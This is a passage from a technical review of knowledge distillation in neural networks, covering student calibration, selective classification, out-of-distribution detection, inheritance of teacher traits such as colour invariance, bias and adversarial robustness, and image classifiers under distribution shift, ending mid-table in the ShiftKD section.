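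$$1 - \frac{\bar H}{2\log 2} \;\le\; \bar c \;\le\; h^{-1}(\bar H)$$

The average reaches the lower limit if every prediction is either certain or split evenly between the two classes, and the upper limit if all predictions are equally confident. The table applies these limits to Sultan's three two-class tasks. The MRPC task is to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases.

| Task | Training of DistilBERT | Entropy | Accuracy | Possible average confidence |
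|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Hard labels | 0.110 | 93.8% | 92.1–97.7% |
| SST-2 | Label smoothing | 0.445 | 95.0% | 67.9–83.7% |
| SST-2 | Distillation from BERT | 0.059 | 94.6% | 95.7–98.9% |
| QNLI | Hard labels | 0.142 | 88.5% | 89.8–96.8% |
| QNLI | Label smoothing | 0.675 | 88.4% | 51.3–59.4% |
| QNLI | Distillation from BERT | 0.121 | 89.2% | 91.3–97.4% |
| MRPC | Hard labels | 0.112 | 81.0% | 91.9–97.6% |
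| MRPC | Label smoothing | 0.690 | 80.3% | 50.3–54.2% |
| MRPC | Distillation from BERT | 0.055 | 82.0% | 96.0–99.0% |

The distilled DistilBERT students are overconfident on all three tasks, by at least 1.1 points on SST-2, 2.1 on QNLI and 14 on MRPC. The models trained with label smoothing are underconfident on these tasks by at least 11, 29 and 26 points, respectively. The ranges for distillation and hard labels overlap too much to show which left the model more overconfident.

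### Softening only the teacher

Zhang and Sabuncu measured calibration directly on images, and their results look like the opposite of Sultan's. When they compared methods with equal average smoothing, label smoothing, Beta smoothing and self-distillation all had a lower ECE than training on hard labels. Self-distillation generally reduced ECE much more than label smoothing, whatever the amount of smoothing.

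Models trained with beta smoothing were also better calibrated than those trained with label smoothing, and they did as well as self-distilled models in most experiments. So, as with accuracy, much of the improvement probably comes from giving ambiguous examples softer targets, and little from information about class similarity.

Temperature explains much of the disagreement with Sultan, who did not soften the teacher's outputs in the main experiments. Zhang and Sabuncu softened the teacher's outputs and left the student at τ = 1. In a separate test with a 34-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, they compared this with the standard method of softening both. The student's ECE was almost identical to the teacher's under the standard method, but the student was generally much better calibrated than the teacher when they softened only the teacher's outputs. This is expected from the loss functions, since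 an ideal student trained at the same temperature as its teacher would be exactly as confident.

Softening the teacher's predictions too much can harm the student's calibration. With one of the two loss weightings (α) that Zhang and Sabuncu tried, ECE became relatively large once the teacher's temperature (τ) exceeded 3, probably because the targets were underconfident. At τ = 4, that student was more accurate than the others but poorly calibrated. They suggest choosing α and τ by cross-entropy on held-out data, which depends on both accuracy and calibration.

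### Copying confidence without accuracy

A student can match its teacher's confidence more easily than its teacher's accuracy. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence in *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*. They distilled image classifiers on CIFAR-100 and split ECE into overconfident and underconfident parts. The overconfident part minus the underconfident part equals average confidence minus accuracy, so their figures also give each network's average confidence.

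Each student was trained twice. The standard run used a temperature of τ = 4 for both the teacher and the student. In the other run, the teacher's logits were first divided by an extra 1.5 to make the teacher less overconfident.

| Teacher → student | Extra softening of teacher | Teacher accuracy | Teacher confidence | Student accuracy | Student confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet32x4 → ShuffleNetV1 | No | 79.4% | 88.7% | 72.7% | 89.6% |
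| ResNet32x4 → ShuffleNetV1 | Yes | 79.4% | 78.8% | 73.7% | 81.9% |
| WRN-40-2 → WRN-16-2 | No | 75.6% | 86.8% | 75.3% | 86.5% |
| WRN-40-2 → WRN-16-2 | Yes | 75.6% | 77.5% | 75.9% | 78.0% |

Without the extra softening, both students were almost exactly as confident as their teachers. WRN-16-2 was also about as accurate as its teacher, so student and teacher were each overconfident by 11 points. ShuffleNetV1 was nearly 7 points less accurate than its teacher, and it was overconfident by 17 points, compared with its teacher's 9.

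In general, if $c$ is average confidence, $a$ is accuracy and the subscripts $S$ and $T$ stand for student and teacher, then

$$c_S - a_S = (c_T - a_T) + (c_S - c_T) + (a_T - a_S)$$

If a student is as confident as its teacher but less accurate, its overconfidence equals the teacher's plus the difference in their accuracy. Even a perfectly calibrated teacher can therefore produce an overconfident student. This happens easily when the networks are large enough to fit the training images closely. The teacher is nearly certain about those images, and the student learns to be nearly certain too, but it makes more mistakes than the teacher on new images.

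Kim and colleagues in effect softened the teacher's outputs more than the student's, dividing the teacher's logits by 6 and the student's by 4. A student that matched the softened outputs perfectly would therefore have logits two-thirds as large as the teacher's. This is a milder version of softening only the teacher, and it cut the overconfidence of WRN-16-2 from 11 points to about 2, but ShuffleNetV1 was still overconfident by 8 points. They don't report calibration for undistilled baselines for these pairs, so we can't tell whether standard distillation made the students better or worse calibrated than hard labels would have.

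Two other works also report that distillation can fail to produce a well-calibrated student. *Distilling Calibrated Student from an Uncalibrated Teacher* (2023) reports that the high weight usually placed on the teacher's term leaves the student poorly calibrated, and that rescaling this term improved calibration but lowered accuracy. In *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, Huang (2026) gives an example in which distilling a large teacher into a small student failed to transfer calibration. Huang instead has the small model output a set of probability distributions, built to contain the large model's distribution with a chosen high probability. The set can be uninformative if the small model is poor, but its width shows when this happens.

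Overconfident teachers also seem to produce less accurate students. Kim and colleagues distilled each of 17 teachers into the same two students. The teachers' calibration error explained 92% of the variance (R²) in the accuracy of one student, WRN-16-2, and 90% for the other, ShuffleNetV2. The teachers' accuracy explained only 68% and 56%. Menon and colleagues' theory predicts something similar, because a teacher's error in estimating the true class probabilities depends on the probabilities it assigns, not only on which class it ranks first.

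I'd expect some of this correlation to reflect softness as well as calibration.

For example, the extra softening worsened the ResNet32x4 teacher's adaptive calibration error from 0.081 to 0.131, yet its student still gained a point of accuracy. This measure, which was also used for the correlations, covers all classes and not just the predicted one. Students also did best with slightly underconfident teachers. Kim and colleagues suggest that such a teacher offsets the hard label, which is a target with 100% confidence.

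On ImageNet, the teacher's overconfidence could cancel the benefit of distillation. MobileNetV1 reached 68.9% accuracy with hard labels, 68.6% with an ordinary ResNet-50 teacher and 71.6% when Kim and colleagues softened that teacher.

### Language models and the teacher's top choice

Students distilled from language models can be well calibrated even when they are much weaker than their teachers. *Distillation Scaling Laws* tested this with 198-million-parameter students, trained at τ = 1 without hard labels. The teachers, trained on a separate part of the same web text collection, were well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.4% to 0.6%. Students trained on the teacher's full next-token distribution were also well calibrated on real text.

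Students trained only on the teacher's top choice were overconfident. Suppose the next word after a certain kind of phrase is "the" 70% of the time and "a" 30% of the time, and the teacher's probabilities are correct. A student trained on the full distribution learns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. A student trained on the top choice is always trained towards "the", so it learns to give "the" a probability near 1, but is right only 70% of the time.

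More training text widened this difference by lowering the ECE of students trained on the teacher's full distribution and raising the ECE of those trained on its top choice. The top-choice students' confidence matched how often they agreed with the teacher's top choice, so they had learned their targets correctly, but those targets left out the teacher's uncertainty.

These students probably avoided ShuffleNetV1's problem because their teachers were already well calibrated and because a small model trained on each stretch of text only once can't memorise the teacher's answers. When it can't distinguish two contexts, it learns the average of the teacher's probabilities for them, which makes it less confident as well as less accurate. With larger teachers, however, students were systematically less confident than the teacher on predictions where their own confidence was low.

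### Deciding when to abstain

Calibration concerns averages, but in many applications users need to know which individual predictions to trust. In selective classification, a system accepts its most confident predictions and passes the rest to a person or another system. The share it accepts is called the coverage, and the error rate among accepted predictions is called the risk. Selective classification depends only on how the model ranks its predictions by confidence, so a badly calibrated model can still do it perfectly.

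Label smoothing damages the ranking. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained networks that differed only in α on ImageNet and on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in which the network classifies every pixel. Label smoothing slightly lowered the error when the system accepted nearly everything, but as coverage fell, the smoothed models soon did worse than those trained with hard labels. Larger values of α did more harm. At a permitted risk of 1% on ImageNet, the models trained with label smoothing could accept almost no images.

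The gradients suggest why. Label smoothing changes the slope of the loss with respect to logit $z_k$ by $\alpha(q_k - 1/K)$. For the class that the model predicts, the average change over the possible labels is

$$\alpha\Bigl(P(\text{correct}) - \frac{1}{K}\Bigr)$$

A positive change pushes the logit down. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the push is about 0.095 for a prediction that is 95% likely to be correct, and 0.04 for one that is 40% likely. Label smoothing therefore suppresses confidence most on the predictions most likely to be correct. A model that fitted the smoothed probabilities perfectly would still rank its predictions correctly, but real models fit some inputs much better than others. Xia and colleagues found that normalising each input's logits after training effectively removed the damage.

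For distillation at τ = 1, the same calculation replaces $1/K$ with the teacher's probability for the predicted class, $p^t_{\hat y}$:

$$\alpha\bigl(P(\text{correct}) - p^t_{\hat y}\bigr)$$

If the teacher's probabilities are accurate, the average change is zero and distillation has no such bias. If the teacher is overconfident, the change is negative and raises the logit, with the largest effect on inputs where the teacher most overestimates its accuracy. When the teacher is good, distillation should therefore harm selective classification less than label smoothing. This prediction follows from the gradients alone and needs testing on trained students.

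### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A classifier's confidence can also help detect inputs that belong to none of its classes. The usual score for such a detector is the AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random familiar input above a random unfamiliar one, which is 50% for a detector that guesses.

*Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks* (Lee and Cheon, 2020) is an early comparison of the two methods on this task. Lee and Cheon trained small image classifiers on house numbers, CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, then tested them on other datasets, such as handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Label smoothing made detection of unfamiliar images worse at every α they tried, including the values that most improved calibration (lowest ECE) on familiar images.

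Self-distilled students detected unfamiliar images about as well as their teachers. Lee and Cheon also tested whether students would inherit the detection ability a teacher gains from outlier exposure, which trains a network to give uniform probabilities on a set of irrelevant images. They applied it only to the teacher. The students were trained only on familiar images with the teacher's soft targets, but they became good detectors too. In one experiment, the teacher's AUROC on handwritten digits was 84.3%, while a student with the same architecture reached 91.0% and one with a different architecture reached 93.3%. On four other image collections, both students were within 1.5 points of the teacher.

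Outlier exposure also helps explain the harm from label smoothing. Label smoothing applies outlier exposure's extra loss term, $H(u,p)$, to familiar images. This trains the network to respond to them a little as if they were unfamiliar, which makes familiar and unfamiliar images harder to tell apart.

The students' calibration did not exactly match the teacher's. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure raised the teacher's ECE from 12.1% to 14.8%, but its student's ECE was 10.6%, lower than the original network's. The networks are small and older, and two of the test sets were so easy that detection was nearly perfect, so the contrast between the methods is more informative than the exact scores.

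Disagreement among the members of an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks, is another sign that an input is unfamiliar. Ordinary distillation loses this information because it trains the student on the average of the members' probabilities. If one member outputs (0.9, 0.1) and another (0.1, 0.9), the average is (0.5, 0.5), the same as when both members output (0.5, 0.5) because the input is ambiguous. To distinguish these cases, the student has to predict a distribution over probability vectors, for instance by outputting the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution.

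Averaging the members' predictions can still reduce overconfidence, since the entropy of the average is at least as high as the members' average entropy. But if all the members have fitted the same training images, they will mostly agree on them, so the targets for a student trained on those images will contain little of the disagreement that makes an ensemble useful on other images.

### Distillation with blended images

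Mixup is a training method that blends pairs of images, and normally their labels, in random proportions. Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, used it only to train the student. Their teachers supplied soft targets for the blended images without ever having trained on such images. The student was a small MobileNetV2, and the CIFAR-100 experiments used a shared temperature of 2 and no hard labels.

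The table gives average confidence minus accuracy in percentage points, so positive numbers mean overconfidence. These differences are safer to use than the reported ECEs, some of which are impossible. ECE cannot be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, but for the undistilled ImageNet network, for example, the reported ECE is 0.127 while confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.159.

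| Teacher | Teacher | Student, ordinary distillation | Student, distillation with mixup | Accuracy of student, ordinary / mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Large | −0.3 | +3.5 | +1.2 | 82.8% / 86.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | +1.2 | +4.7 | +3.0 | 82.8% / 85.8% |
| ResNet152V2 | +6.2 | +6.0 | +4.8 | 82.0% / 84.1% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | −2.9 | −3.1 | −3.6 | 79.6% / 81.1% |

The undistilled baseline, with 81.05% accuracy, was overconfident by 10 or 14 points, depending on which of two conflicting confidence figures is right. Every student was much better calibrated. The students also resembled their teachers in calibration, and the underconfident ConvNeXt-Tiny teacher produced underconfident students.

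Medina and colleagues' results suggest that mixup was not the main cause of the better calibration, although they say it was. Ordinary distillation without mixup removed most of the baseline's overconfidence. Adding mixup removed another one to two points with three of the teachers and made the ConvNeXt-Tiny student slightly more underconfident. Mixup had a larger effect on accuracy, which rose by 1.5 to 3.5 points.

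Higher temperatures lowered the students' confidence further. This generally improved calibration with the two strongest teachers, but with ConvNeXt-Tiny, ECE rose from 0.036 at τ = 2 to 0.067 at τ = 10. Softer training is therefore risky unless the student is known to be overconfident.

Medina and colleagues also studied how the networks respond to a blend $\tilde x$ that contains a share $w$ of image $x_i$ and $1-w$ of image $x_j$. A perfectly linear network would blend its two predictions in the same proportions. They measured the departure from this as

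$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(w\,p(x_i) + (1-w)\,p(x_j),\; p(\tilde x)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

In every pair, the student was closer to linear than its teacher. Medina and colleagues attribute the students' higher accuracy on corrupted images to this greater linearity.

The ConvNeXt-Tiny student is the fairest test, because its accuracy on clean images was almost the same as the baseline's (81.1%). At the highest severity of corruption, it was more accurate than the baseline on five of the six types. It reached 51.3% against 26.9% with reduced contrast, and 53.2% against 46.9% in fog. It did worse on pixelated images, with 14.1% against 19.5%. The gains are larger than clean accuracy would predict, but the comparison didn't include ordinary distillation, so we can't tell how much of them comes from the teacher and how much from mixup. The corruption results also measure only accuracy, so they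 don't show whether the students' confidence fell when it should have.

### Calibration under distribution shift

A student that is well calibrated on ordinary data can become overconfident under shift if its accuracy falls but its confidence doesn't. Label smoothing alone did not reliably protect against this in experiments by Roschewitz and colleagues.

Zhang and colleagues compared accuracy with ECE for distilled students in their ShiftKD benchmark. They describe a strong negative correlation on the shifted test data, meaning that more accurate students had lower calibration error, but they call the correlation weak in the figure caption. Even a strong correlation would be partly arithmetic. If several overconfident students are equally confident, each extra point of accuracy removes a point of overconfidence without improving their uncertainty estimates. ECE on validation data from the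 training distribution was only weakly related to accuracy on the shifted data, so it is a poor basis for choosing a student.

Their experiment on Colored MNIST shows more directly how distillation can make overconfidence worse. Because the colours were reversed at test time, the teacher classified only about 12% of the digits correctly, yet its logits formed two well-separated groups, a sign of high confidence. The undistilled student's logits clustered near zero, a sign of low confidence. After distillation, the student's logits partly recovered the teacher's two groups, but its accuracy stayed near 13%. Zhang and colleagues count the recovered confidence as a benefit of distillation, but it makes the student less trustworthy, because nearly nine out of ten of its predictions are wrong.

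## What a student inherits on inputs it never saw

Apart from any regularising effect, a distilled student may inherit its particular teacher's behaviour on shifted data, including its weaknesses. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) looked for this kind of inheritance by training teachers to have properties that the student's own training did not encourage, then checking whether the student acquired them.

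### Invariance to colour

In one experiment, Ojha and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 teacher on ImageNet photographs with random changes to brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, so that it learned to ignore them. They distilled it into a ResNet-18 at τ = 4, with equal weight on the teacher's outputs and the hard labels. The student saw the photographs only in their original colours. They then recoloured 50,000 validation images and counted how often each network made the same prediction before and after.

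| Network | Same prediction after recolouring | Accuracy on original images |
|---|---|---|
| Colour-trained teacher | 92.5% | 75.3% |
| Undistilled ResNet-18 | 71.3% | 70.0% |
| Student of an ordinary ResNet-50 | 74.0% | 71.0% |
| Student of the colour-trained teacher | 82.1% | 71.0% |

The student of the ordinary ResNet-50 is the control for regularisation, because it also learned from soft targets, with the same loss and temperature. It gained 2.7 points and the other student gained 10.8, so about three quarters of the larger gain depended on the choice of teacher. If soft targets worked only by curbing overconfidence or by reducing the noise in hard labels, the two gains should have been about the same. Higher accuracy in general can't explain the difference either, because the two students were equally accurate.

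The two teachers' soft targets might still have differed in softness, since networks trained on altered images tend to be less confident. In an appendix experiment that partly addresses this, Ojha and colleagues made soft labels without a teacher, by adding random noise to each hard label and applying a softmax. These labels raised ResNet-18's accuracy to 70.5%, but made its predictions only marginally more stable under recolouring, far less than the colour-trained teacher did. The gain in stability therefore depends on which soft labels are used. A stricter test would match the softness of the two sets of targets, as Zhang and Sabuncu did when they swapped teachers.

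A student can learn to ignore colour without seeing recoloured images, probably because ordinary photographs already vary in colour. If the teacher gives similar probabilities for a red car and a blue one, a student that relies on colour will match those targets poorly.

Students can also inherit a property at the expense of accuracy. Ojha and colleagues used a teacher trained on photographs restyled to look like paintings, which made it rely on shape more than texture. They tested it on images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. Of the teacher's answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 81% matched the shape, compared with 21% for an undistilled ResNet-18. Distillation raised the student's figure to 26% or 50%, depending on the weight of the teacher's term. The student that reached 50% was only 61.5% accurate on ordinary photographs, close to its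 teacher's 60.2%.

The student inherited much less from a teacher that was a different kind of network. Under a stronger colour change, the ResNet-50 teacher raised the share of the student's predictions that stayed the same from 60.8% to 75.3%, while a Swin transformer raised it only to 62.5%. Ojha and colleagues suggest that current distillation methods cannot overcome the differences in how transformers and convolutional networks learn the task.

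### Domains that only the teacher had seen

Ojha and colleagues also trained teachers on several domains and left one or two of them out of the student's training. For digits, the teacher was trained on ordinary grey images, digits on randomly coloured backgrounds and digits on patches of natural photographs. The student had the same architecture but was trained only on the grey digits. Two further experiments used images of everyday objects from four domains, training the teacher on all four and the student on three.

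| Domain unseen by the student | Accuracy of undistilled baseline | Accuracy of distilled student | Change on the student's own domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits on coloured backgrounds | 72.9% | 91.8% | −0.2 |
| Digits on photographic backgrounds | 56.1% | 67.9% | −0.2 |
| Caltech 101 object photographs | 54.3% | 71.8% | −0.3 to +1.2 |
| Photographs, after training on sketches, cartoons and art | 40.9% | 49.9% | +1.1 to +3.2 |

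On coloured backgrounds, a student that matched the teacher's internal features instead of its outputs did better still, with 97.1%.

The gains on unseen domains are much larger than those on familiar ones, so higher accuracy alone doesn't explain them. But these experiments lack the control that makes the colour result convincing. Without a teacher trained only on the student's domains, we can't tell how much the student would have gained from any soft targets. These teachers had trained on the domains used to test the student, so the student benefited indirectly from data it never saw. The same applies to students of foundation models, which have trained on far larger collections.

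Ojha and colleagues give an example of a student inheriting its teacher's bias, using a network that classifies the gender of faces. They trained the teacher on 4,000 faces from each of six racial groups and none from a seventh. The student trained on 3,850 faces, more than half of them from the seventh group. This mix was chosen so that a network trained without a teacher did roughly equally well on every group. Distillation raised the student's overall accuracy but helped least on the seventh group, so the choice of training data did not protect the student from the teacher's bias.

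A student language model can acquire a teacher's trait from data with no apparent connection to that trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a finding by Cloud and colleagues that a student can acquire a teacher's preference for owls from number sequences. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found the effect without shared initial weights, training data or architecture, although early results had suggested that the two models had to start from the same weights.

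### Recovering a linear teacher

Ojha and colleagues explain inheritance with a linear classifier. Suppose each input has $m$ features and the teacher's logit is $w_t^\top x + b_t$, with a positive logit for one class and a negative logit for the other. A hard label requires only that the student's logit have the right sign at that training point, and many different classifiers usually satisfy all the labels. Matching the teacher's logits instead gives one equation per point:

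$$w_s^\top x_i + b_s = w_t^\top x_i + b_t$$

The student has $m+1$ unknowns, its $m$ weights and its bias. If $m+1$ of the training points are linearly independent after appending a constant 1 to each, the equations have exactly one solution. The teacher's parameters solve them, so the student must equal the teacher on every input, however far from the training data.

For example, suppose the two features are shape and colour, and the teacher's logit is twice the shape value, whatever the colour.

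| Training point (shape, colour) | Hard label | Teacher's logit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Positive | 2 |
| (−1, −1) | Negative | −2 |
| (2, 1) | Positive | 4 |

A student trained on hard labels could classify all three points correctly using shape alone or colour alone. If it used colour alone, it would misclassify a new point at (1, −1), where colour no longer agrees with shape. Matching the teacher's logits prevents the student from relying on colour, because the first two equations make the bias 0 and the sum of the weights 2, and the third then makes the weight on shape 2 and the weight on colour 0.

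The argument fails if the third point is (2, 2). The teacher's logits are still 2, −2 and 4, but colour now equals shape at every training point, so any two weights that add up to 2 will fit. In *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, Phuong and Lampert (2019) worked out which weights gradient descent finds when several sets fit the data, for a linear student without a bias, trained on soft targets alone from initial weights of zero. The student recovers the teacher exactly if there are at least as many training points as dimensions, drawn from a continuous distribution. With fewer points, it learns only the projection of the teacher's weights onto the span of the data, because every gradient step lies in that span.

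*Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) extends this to a student with any initial weights $w_0$. If $P_X$ is the projection onto the span of the data, the final weights are

$$\hat w = w_0 + P_X(w_t - w_0)$$

Outside that span, the student's weights stay at their initial values. In the example, a student that starts at zero ends with a weight of 1 on shape and 1 on colour. At (1, −1) its logit is 0, while the teacher's is 2, so the student is undecided when shape and colour disagree. Linear recovery therefore helps least against a correlation shift when the correlation in the training data is perfect.

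Deep students only approximate the recovery of the teacher's function that is possible in the linear case, for several reasons. Two flexible networks can give the same outputs on every training image but different outputs on other images. A small student may be unable to represent its teacher's function. The usual loss also includes hard labels, which pull even a linear student away from the teacher's logits. Training may also end with the student far from matching the teacher, even when a match is possible.

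Ojha and colleagues drew planes through random triplets of images and compared the regions that teacher and student digit classifiers assigned to each class, with a score of 1 for identical regions. On coloured backgrounds, the undistilled baseline scored 0.42 against the teacher and the distilled student scored 0.67. On photographic backgrounds, they scored 0.47 and 0.59. Distillation moved the student's decision boundaries towards the teacher's, but the two still differed considerably.

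### Low fidelity on ordinary images

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, found that students copy their teachers poorly even on ordinary test data. They measured this fidelity mainly by how often student and teacher make the same top prediction, and trained the students without hard labels to give them the best chance of matching the teacher.

On handwritten digits, a student given enough data agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on more than 99% of test images. The teacher had trained on only 200 images and misclassified about 15% of the test set, so the student must have copied nearly all of its mistakes. On CIFAR-100, however, agreement between a ResNet-56 teacher and a ResNet-56 student stayed below 80%, even with 50,000 generated images added to the student's training set. On ImageNet, agreement in self-distillation was 85.5%.

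Agreement figures like these overstate how much a student copies its teacher, because two accurate networks agree whenever both are right. Stanton and colleagues therefore compared each teacher with a student distilled from another, separately trained teacher. These students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own student did.

Lack of capacity can't be the main reason students disagree with their teachers, since a student with the teacher's architecture could in principle match it perfectly. When Stanton and colleagues tested this with ResNet-20 networks, agreement even on the training images was only 79% after 300 passes through the data, and 83% after 5,000. They then started students partway between random weights and the teacher's final weights. Students that started with a 25% share of the teacher's weights still settled on a poor solution, but those that started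 with 37.5% reached nearly 100% agreement. Training from an ordinary starting point had therefore failed to find a solution the network could represent.

Low fidelity does not always reduce accuracy. A self-distilled student can only beat its teacher by disagreeing with it, and in the ResNet-56 experiment, adding more generated images raised fidelity but lowered accuracy. When the teacher was a more accurate ensemble of three networks, fidelity and accuracy rose together. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* later studied self-distillation across training sets of different sizes and found a strong positive correlation between students' gains in agreement with the teacher and their gains in accuracy.

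The results on unseen styles help reconcile these findings with those of Ojha and colleagues, who distilled a VGG-19 into a ResNet-18 on ImageNet and measured how often the two networks agreed on altered images that neither had trained on. The last column below shows how much disagreements fell relative to the baseline.

| Test images | Agreement of baseline with teacher | Agreement of student with teacher | Disagreements removed |
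|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.6% | 77.2% | 7% |
| Sketches | 33.6% | 37.6% | 6% |
| Repainted in another style | 21.7% | 28.8% | 9% |
| Edges only | 26.3% | 31.3% | 7% |
| Conflicting shape and texture | 22.8% | 29.3% | 8% |
| Silhouettes | 12.8% | 31.3% | 21% |

On ordinary photographs, agreement rose by less than two points, which fits what Stanton and colleagues found. It rose more on unseen styles, mostly because the networks disagreed more often on those to begin with. Distillation removed 6% to 9% of the disagreements on every kind of image except silhouettes, where the student's score varied a lot between runs. The teacher's influence is therefore about as weak on most unseen styles as on photographs. Some of that influence may not be specific to this teacher, because Ojha and colleagues did not include a student of another teacher in this test.

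Fidelity is also different from inheriting a property. A student can learn to ignore colour as its teacher does and still confuse different breeds of dog from those its teacher confuses. Inheritance was also partial, as the student of the colour-trained teacher closed only about half the gap between the undistilled baseline and the teacher.

How much a student copies also depends on how much information the teacher's outputs add to the hard labels. In Mason-Williams and colleagues' Tiny-ImageNet experiments, self-distilled students disagreed with the ordinary, nearly certain teacher on 15.1% of test images, while separately trained copies of the teacher disagreed with it on 15.3%. With the softer teacher, trained on randomly altered images, the figures were 13.6% and 19.6%. The colour-trained teacher also learned from altered images, which may be one reason its student inherited so much.

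When the teacher was trained on altered images, the student's agreement with it on test images the teacher got wrong rose by about 12 points over the best control, far more than on images it got right. Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that distillation transfers the teacher's errors more strongly than its correct predictions. Part of this difference is probably because separately trained networks already agree on most images the teacher classifies correctly, which leaves less room for agreement to rise. Even so, a student clearly can inherit its teacher's errors.

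### Adversarial perturbations

Early tests of whether students inherit adversarial robustness gave conflicting results. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) used a ResNet-18 teacher that had trained on adversarial images and had 44.5% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Its students trained only on clean images, without hard labels, and had 38% to 40% accuracy under attack. Students of an ordinary teacher had 0.0%, even with soft targets at a temperature of 30, so softening alone gave no protection. Defensive distillation, an earlier technique, had seemed to protect networks through softening, but it only hid the gradients that attackers use, and better attacks defeated it.

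Even in these experiments, a student could easily lose its teacher's robustness. A larger teacher with 45.8% accuracy under attack produced a student with only 5.5% accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a teacher with 28.4% produced a student with 1.3%, and putting a 5% weight on hard labels reduced the student's accuracy to 0.02%.

Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, found that a student did not inherit its teacher's robustness on ImageNet. Under attack, the teacher had 59.4% accuracy, compared with 1.5% for the student and 2.0% for a network trained without distillation. They put half the weight on hard labels, which may partly explain the difference from the CIFAR-10 result.

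Another possible reason is that a deep network can match its teacher's output on an image and still respond very differently to small changes in it, whereas two linear classifiers that agree at enough points also have the same slopes. Shao and colleagues trained the student to match the teacher's input gradients as well as its outputs. These gradients measure how the teacher's loss changes with each pixel. Accuracy under attack rose to 37.5%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 66.3% to 54.2%.

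A student can also inherit its teacher's vulnerability to adversarial images. Ojha and colleagues found that images designed to fool a VGG-19 teacher fooled an undistilled VGG-11 62% of the time and a VGG-11 distilled from that teacher 70% of the time. Images designed to fool an unrelated network fooled both VGG-11s about equally often (69% and 71%), so the distilled student had acquired some weaknesses specific to its teacher.

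Later methods usually train the student on adversarial images as well, but a more robust teacher still doesn't guarantee a more robust student. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, compared teachers on CIFAR-10. One with 73.7% accuracy under attack produced a student with 44.1%, while one with 56.9% produced a student with 52.2%. The teachers that worked badly were very confident even on images designed to fool the student, and their students overfitted. Teacher size did not explain the pattern. When Lee and Chung mixed hard labels into a good teacher's outputs, its student became less stable under attack.

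In one study, the best predictor of a student's robustness was the share of its adversarial images that also worked against the teacher. This share was 98% for the 56.9% teacher and 20% for the 73.7% teacher. Giving these images more weight during training made the students more robust.

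## Image classifiers tested under distribution shift

Distilled image classifiers usually do better on shifted images than undistilled baselines, often by one to five percentage points. The reason is much less clear. The gain depends heavily on the student's architecture and the quality of the baseline. None of the studies below compares hard labels, label smoothing and ordinary distillation on the same shifted images.

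### The ShiftKD benchmark

The broadest test is the ShiftKD benchmark, which Zhang and colleagues first posted in 2023 and revised in 2025. It covers more than 30 methods for distilling students and for altering or selecting their training images. The main teacher is a ResNet-50 and the main student is a ResNet-18, both pretrained on ImageNet.

Three of the five data sets represent diversity shift. PACS has about 10,000 images in seven classes and four domains (art paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches). OfficeHome has 65 classes in four domains, and DomainNet has 345 classes in six. The networks train on all the domains but one and are tested on the remaining one.

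The other two data sets represent correlation shift. In CelebA-Blond, the task is to classify faces by gender, which is correlated with blond hair in the training images but not in the test images. ColorMNIST is a version of Colored MNIST with two labels and two colours.

Zhang and colleagues choose among versions of a model by their accuracy on validation images from the training domains. This is realistic, because a developer has no images from an unseen domain. But it favours models that use misleading features, since those features still work on the validation images.

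The table gives average accuracy on the shifted test data. The last column is the student's gain over the baseline divided by the teacher's lead over the baseline.

| Data set | Teacher | Undistilled baseline | Plain distillation | Gain (points) | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 82.6% | 76.0% | 81.1% | 5.1 | 78% |
| OfficeHome | 70.7% | 63.5% | 65.4% | 2.0 | 27% |
| DomainNet | 38.8% | 34.4% | 37.5% | 3.1 | 70% |
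| CelebA-Blond | 84.7% | 83.9% | 84.6% | 0.6 | – |
| ColorMNIST | 11.9% | 11.0% | 12.9% | 1.9 | – |

The share means little for the last two data sets because the teacher led the baseline by less than a point on each. Over three runs, the distilled student's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.4 points on CelebA-Blond and 1.2 on ColorMNIST.

All three networks score between 11% and 13% on ColorMNIST, far below the 50% that random guessing would give, because the link between colour and label is reversed at test time. Colour disagrees with the label on 20% of images in one training domain and 10% in the other, but on 90% of test images. A classifier that used colour alone would score 80% and 90% in training and 10% at test. The networks' test scores are close to that 10%, so they must be relying on colour almost all the time.

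The student's small gain on ColorMNIST is weak evidence of robustness, because anything that makes a network learn the colours less well moves its score up towards 50%. For instance, discarding a quarter of the training images raised the distilled student's score from 12.9% to between 14.0% and 14.7%. In another experiment in the same paper, distillation raised the student's score only from 10.2% to 10.3%, even though the teacher scored 23.8%.

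### Other students and better baselines

The ResNet-18 in the main table is an unusually favourable choice of student. Zhang and colleagues repeated the PACS experiment with five other students. The table below shows how many points each gained from distillation, by test domain.

| Student | Art | Cartoons | Photographs | Sketches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4.5 | 6.1 | 0.2 | 9.7 | 5.1 |
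| ResNet-34 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
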